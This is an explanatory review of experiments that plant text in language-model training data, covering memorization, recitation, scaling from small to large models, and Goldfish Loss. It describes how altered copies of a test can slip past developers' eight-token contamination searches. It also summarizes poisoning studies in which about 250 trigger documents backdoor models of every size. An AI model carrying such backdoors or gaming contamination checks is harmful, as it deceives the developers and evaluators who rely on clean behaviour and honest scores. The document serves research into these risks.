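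Researchers trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. When given the first half of a 50-token sequence, a model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced the second half exactly for 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model, which still completed up to about 40% of them. When they also deleted any passage that shared five consecutive tokens with a sequence, the model completed about 1%.

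The researchers searched the original data for slightly different versions of a random selection of these completions and found some for every one. Other completions continued a simple pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. These made up a larger share of the remaining completions as the filter became stricter.

We also can't assume that the other 60% depended on exact copies. Repeated runs on the same data can differ, as the exam questions showed, so a second model trained on the full data would probably have failed to complete some of the sequences too.

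When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment in their shared training run, their model completed a higher share of the sequences, 74.4%, without having trained on an exact copy. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because both depend on which sequences the researchers chose and how many near-copies the rest of the data contained. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model also trained on about six times as much text as the first.

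Recitation alone therefore doesn't prove that a particular text was in the training data. How much this matters depends on the claim. A near-copy with different punctuation may concern a copyright owner as much as an exact one, but it would not support an allegation that the developer used a particular file.

Someone could also exploit the gap deliberately. Liu and colleagues took recent texts of about 250 tokens and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each, either by replacing tokens with random ones or by randomly changing the case of letters. They then fine-tuned existing models on the damaged versions of a text. Even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the texts exactly after training on versions in which about half the tokens were random. Training on short chunks of a text surrounded by random tokens mostly failed to produce this result.

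Developers often check for contamination by searching their training data for stretches of text that match a test question. The Llama 3 developers, for example, looked for matches of eight tokens. Replacing tokens at regular intervals can keep every matching stretch shorter than eight tokens, so a model could recite the test even though the search found no overlap.

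## Whether results from small models hold for large ones

Most experiments with planted items use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters because training larger ones costs too much. A developer who applies the results to a larger model has to assume that the results scale, which can mean at least four things. The table illustrates each meaning with private addresses planted in the training data of a small and a large model.

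| What holds | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction | Planting an address makes both models more likely to reveal it |
| Order | The addresses that leak most from the small model also leak most from the large one |
| Predictable size | Measurements on small models correctly forecast how often the large one reveals an address |
| Dose | The number of copies that makes the small model reveal an address is also the number the large one needs |

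One of these can hold without the others. For example, if the large model needs half as many copies of every address, the direction and order still hold and the size may be predictable, but the dose is different.

### Larger models learn more from the same text

Chang and colleagues planted their invented passages in the training data of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The average exposure produced a larger immediate gain in the larger model, whether passages were repeated word for word, reworded or shown only once. The researchers trained the smaller model at the larger one's learning rate, so a difference in learning rate can't explain the result.

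Among the Hubble models trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model memorized more than the 1-billion-parameter model on every task at the same dose, and that its memorization was measurable at lower doses. Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated their ten experiments with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Planted test questions inflated scores more in the larger models, and the smaller models answered fewer questions about the fictional texts. But even the smallest model learned to repeat its prompt after the trigger phrase.

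Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, give more detailed figures. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on the same 83 billion tokens, about 2% of which came from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. They planted 500 long passages at each dose, from 1 to 128. To test recitation, they gave the model 500 tokens of a passage and compared its continuation with the next 500. Overlap in the table is the length of the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, as a fraction of the original's length. Unrelated passages score about 0.18. The log-likelihoods, in nats per token, are converted from the paper's perplexities.

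| Dose | Overlap, 1B | Overlap, 8B | Log-likelihood, 1B | Log-likelihood, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −3.26 | −2.78 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.19 | −2.54 | −1.23 |
| 64 | 0.52 | 0.89 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| 128 | 0.74 | 0.97 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Between doses of 1 and 8, log-likelihood rose by 0.72 nats per token in the smaller model and 1.55 in the larger one, although neither recited noticeably more. The larger model also recited more after 64 copies than the smaller one did after 128. So when the amount of text is fixed, larger models need a lower dose to recite.

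Some results appear only in the larger model. Wei and colleagues expected models to memorize popular books better than unpopular ones, because other web pages discuss the popular ones. They found no noticeable difference in the 1-billion-parameter model and a slight one in the 8-billion-parameter model. Only the larger Hubble model could generate biographical details after training on paraphrases. But when Xu and colleagues started the prompt 64 or 128 tokens into a passage instead of at its beginning, the 3-billion-parameter model recited slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter one.

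### Parameters, tokens and tokens per parameter

Anyone comparing two model sizes also has to decide how much text each model trains on, because the comparison can't hold both the amount of text and the number of tokens per parameter fixed. If both models train on the same text, the smaller one gets more tokens per parameter, and matching the tokens per parameter means training the larger one on more text.

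Both Hubble models were trained on 500 billion tokens, about 500 per parameter for the smaller model and 63 for the larger one. Wei and colleagues put this at roughly 22 and 3.7 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, the amount of text that gives the best model for a given computing budget, often taken to be 20 tokens per parameter. The larger model may therefore have memorized more because it is larger, or because it had much less text to fit into each parameter.

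If tokens per parameter are kept fixed, the corpus grows with the model, so a fixed number of copies becomes a smaller share of the data and the copies are further apart. Hubble models of a given size memorize less when the corpus is larger, so the effects of more parameters and more text would partly cancel. To separate these effects, researchers need to train several model sizes on several amounts of text.

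### Do small and large models rank training data alike?

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether whole training sets, rather than planted items, rank in the same order for small and large models. Six of the ten sets they compared came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and the other four came from methods that select useful data. They trained models with 40 to 760 million parameters on each set, with a fixed number of tokens per parameter, and measured the loss on six test sets.

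With that ratio fixed, training computation grows with the square of the number of parameters, so a 57-million-parameter model takes about 1/175 as much as a 760-million-parameter one. Even so, the training sets that gave the small model a low loss generally did the same for the large one. With 40 million parameters, the agreement was still strong on four of the tests but weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, which test question answering. On individual questions, agreement was strong for the great majority in HellaSwag but weaker in SQuAD. Like the linear datamodeling score, these correlations can be high even if the effects differ in size.

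The researchers also computed attribution scores with small image classifiers and used the scores to predict the losses of a large one. On one dataset, classifiers 1,000 times smaller did almost as well as the large one, with a linear datamodeling score of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both scores are low, so the result mostly shows that a small model can replace a large one in a method that isn't very accurate.

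Even if small and large models give similar results for whole sources, they may not for individual documents. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues found that the ranking of individual blocks of text hardly carried over between runs of the same model with different seeds, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for a larger model.

### Forecasting the size of an effect

Developers can forecast some properties of a large model from smaller ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But that loss is averaged over a huge amount of text, of which a planted item is a tiny part. Lesci and colleagues could predict average memorization in the larger Pythia models from the smaller ones, which is the best evidence that memorization can be forecast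 this way too.

Most of the planted experiments can't test a forecast of how larger models will behave. Chang et al. and Wei et al. each used two model sizes, and a straight line can be drawn through any two points. Testing the line requires at least one more size that wasn't used to fit it.

Forecasts from small models are especially risky for skills. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of their training data with synthetic school math problems. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model got much better at such problems and solved some that needed more steps than any in its training data. The 546-million-parameter model also acquired some of this skill, but the 179-million-parameter one did not, so a test on only the smallest model would have missed the effect.

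The jump may be partly due to the test, in which one mistake is enough to fail, as with exact recall. Measuring log-likelihood might have revealed progress in the smallest model. Khaddaj and colleagues found that small models' losses could predict a larger model's losses on HellaSwag even when the small models' answers were no better than guesses.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the same number of planted documents affects small and large models alike. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, at about 20 tokens per parameter, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training data. Each document starts with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger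 phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the pattern writes gibberish whenever its prompt contains the trigger.

To detect this, they compared the perplexity of a model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is roughly the number of next tokens that seem plausible at each step, so it is high for gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly degraded. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack did not succeed.

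The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text.

"Near-constant" is a fair description, but three doses give only a coarse measurement. The required number lies somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at every size, so it could double from one size to another undetected. Better evidence comes from the runs with 500 documents, where models of all sizes began responding to the trigger at about the same fraction of training. By then they had trained on the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of ordinary text. The researchers trained three models with different seeds for each combination, 72 in all, and the results for different sizes overlapped.

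Souly and colleagues also resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model needed more poisoned examples when many appeared in the same batch. They suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn such a behaviour.

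The pattern was similar when Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

These are simple behaviours, and more complex ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviours planted in pretraining survive post-training. When they continued pretraining the Pythia model on clean data, the language switch slowly faded.

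### Why a larger corpus dilutes facts more than triggers

In Hubble, training on five times as much text noticeably weakened memorization, whereas a 20-fold difference had little effect on the trigger. One possible reason is that the larger corpora in the trigger experiment were used to train larger models, which learn more from each exposure. That can't be the whole explanation, because the attack worked about as well when Souly and colleagues trained their two smallest models on half or twice the standard amount of text.

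The rarity of the trigger probably matters. Ordinary text almost never contains it, so later training is unlikely to change how the model responds to it. A fact about a person's birthplace consists of words that appear in many other contexts, and training on those contexts can interfere with the model's recall of the fact. Planting triggers and facts at the same doses in the same models would test this explanation.

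The model also has less to learn from the poisoned documents. Almost any random tokens count as gibberish, and all 250 documents teach the same response. To state a birthplace, the model has to produce one particular answer, perhaps after training on it only four times. The gibberish test may also hide some dilution, because a perplexity increase of 200 is so far above the threshold of 50 that the effect could weaken a lot and still count as a success.

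The distance between exposures also differs. The 250 documents were on average about 48 million tokens apart in the smallest model's data and a billion apart in the largest model's. Both distances are far below the learnability threshold of 105 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues estimated. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 60 billion tokens apart, and by Chang and colleagues' forgetting line, only about 6% of the gain from one document would remain by the next. At that scale, 250 documents may not be enough if triggers fade as quickly as facts, but may still be enough if rarity protects triggers from fading.

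### Planted books in a model with 70 billion parameters

A few developers have planted text in much larger training runs. *Apertus* (2025) describes open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The developers used the method of Xu and colleagues. They repeated Gutenberg passages 1 to 128 times and withheld other passages. They planted one set of passages in the first 9 trillion tokens of the larger model's training data and another in the next 3 trillion.

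Neither model recited the passages. The 70-billion-parameter model's average overlap was 0.178 for withheld passages and 0.188 for passages planted 128 times. Xu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model had scored 0.97 at the same dose.

The Apertus developers used a training method designed to prevent recitation, so this difference doesn't show that larger models or larger corpora prevent it. The method, Goldfish Loss, comes from *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024). It leaves some tokens out of the loss, so the model doesn't learn to predict them. In Apertus, a fixed rule selects these tokens based on the 50 tokens before each one, so it leaves out the same tokens in every exact copy of a passage.

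In Apertus, Goldfish Loss left about 2% of tokens out of the loss calculation, or about ten in a 500-token continuation. If the model guessed each of these correctly half the time, it would get all ten right only about once in a thousand attempts. In an extreme test in the 2024 paper, a 7-billion-parameter model trained 100 times on 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 with the ordinary loss and none with Goldfish Loss, which was applied at a stronger setting than in Apertus.

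The spacing of the copies may also have prevented recitation. In the larger model's data, 128 copies spread over 9 trillion tokens are about 70 billion tokens apart, compared with 0.65 billion in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. To separate the effects of spacing and Goldfish Loss, the developers would have needed a model of the same size trained on the same data with the ordinary loss. Since both Apertus models stayed close to the baseline, comparing them can't show how memorization changes with size.

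A model can also learn from a passage without being able to recite it. In another experiment, Xu and colleagues replaced the first 4,000 tokens of each passage with different text in each copy, and tested the part that stayed the same. The 8-billion-parameter model's log-likelihood for that part rose from −4.41 nats per token at a dose of 1 to −1.29 at a dose of 128, yet overlap stayed at about 0.18. The Apertus models could likewise have learned a great deal about planted passages they couldn't recite.

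Of the 10,672 passages tested in Apertus, 22 had an overlap of at least 0.7. All came from famous works such as Shakespeare's plays, Keats's poems and the Bible, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the training data, so their true dose was higher than the developers had assigned. These other copies often had different line breaks, so the rule left out different tokens and the model could learn from one copy what was missing in another. Hubble's developers avoided extra copies by removing matching documents from the web data.

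The passages planted in the first 9 trillion tokens also seemed to be memorized better than the later ones, the opposite of the result in Hubble's timing runs. But this comparison covers only the most strongly memorized 5% of passages, and the developers warn that the two sets may differ in complexity.

### How far the experiments are from commercial models

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

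operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to compute the gradient. The largest Hubble run, with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10¹¹) = 2.4 × 10²² operations. The table compares this figure with those for the largest models in other experiments.

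| Experiment | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 2.7 billion | 210 billion | 78 | 3.4 × 10²¹ |
| Xu and colleagues | 8 billion | 83 billion | 10 | 4.0 × 10²¹ |
| Souly and colleagues | 13 billion | 260 billion | 20 | 2.0 × 10²² |
| Hubble | 8 billion | 500 billion | 63 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| Apertus | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

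According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that this figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply that the strongest models could have used more, since Kaplan said only "most". A run of 10²⁶ operations would be about 4,200 times as large as Hubble's largest run and 16 times as large as the bigger Apertus run.

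How strongly a planted item would affect a model depends on more than the number of training operations. With 10²⁶ operations, a developer could train a model with about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, or one with 290 billion parameters on 58 trillion. If 250 planted documents were spread evenly through the data, they would be about 73 billion tokens apart for the larger model and 230 billion for the smaller one. The smaller model would probably learn less from each document and have longer to forget it before the next.

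Newer planting experiments still use relatively small models. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used 3-billion-parameter models and about 103 billion tokens, and the twin experiment by Banaei and colleagues used a model with a billion parameters. Developers could learn more about large models by planting items in training runs they already plan to do. In the Apertus experiment, the Gutenberg passages made up well under 0.1% of the training data, and the withheld passages served as a baseline, so a second 70-billion-parameter model was not needed.
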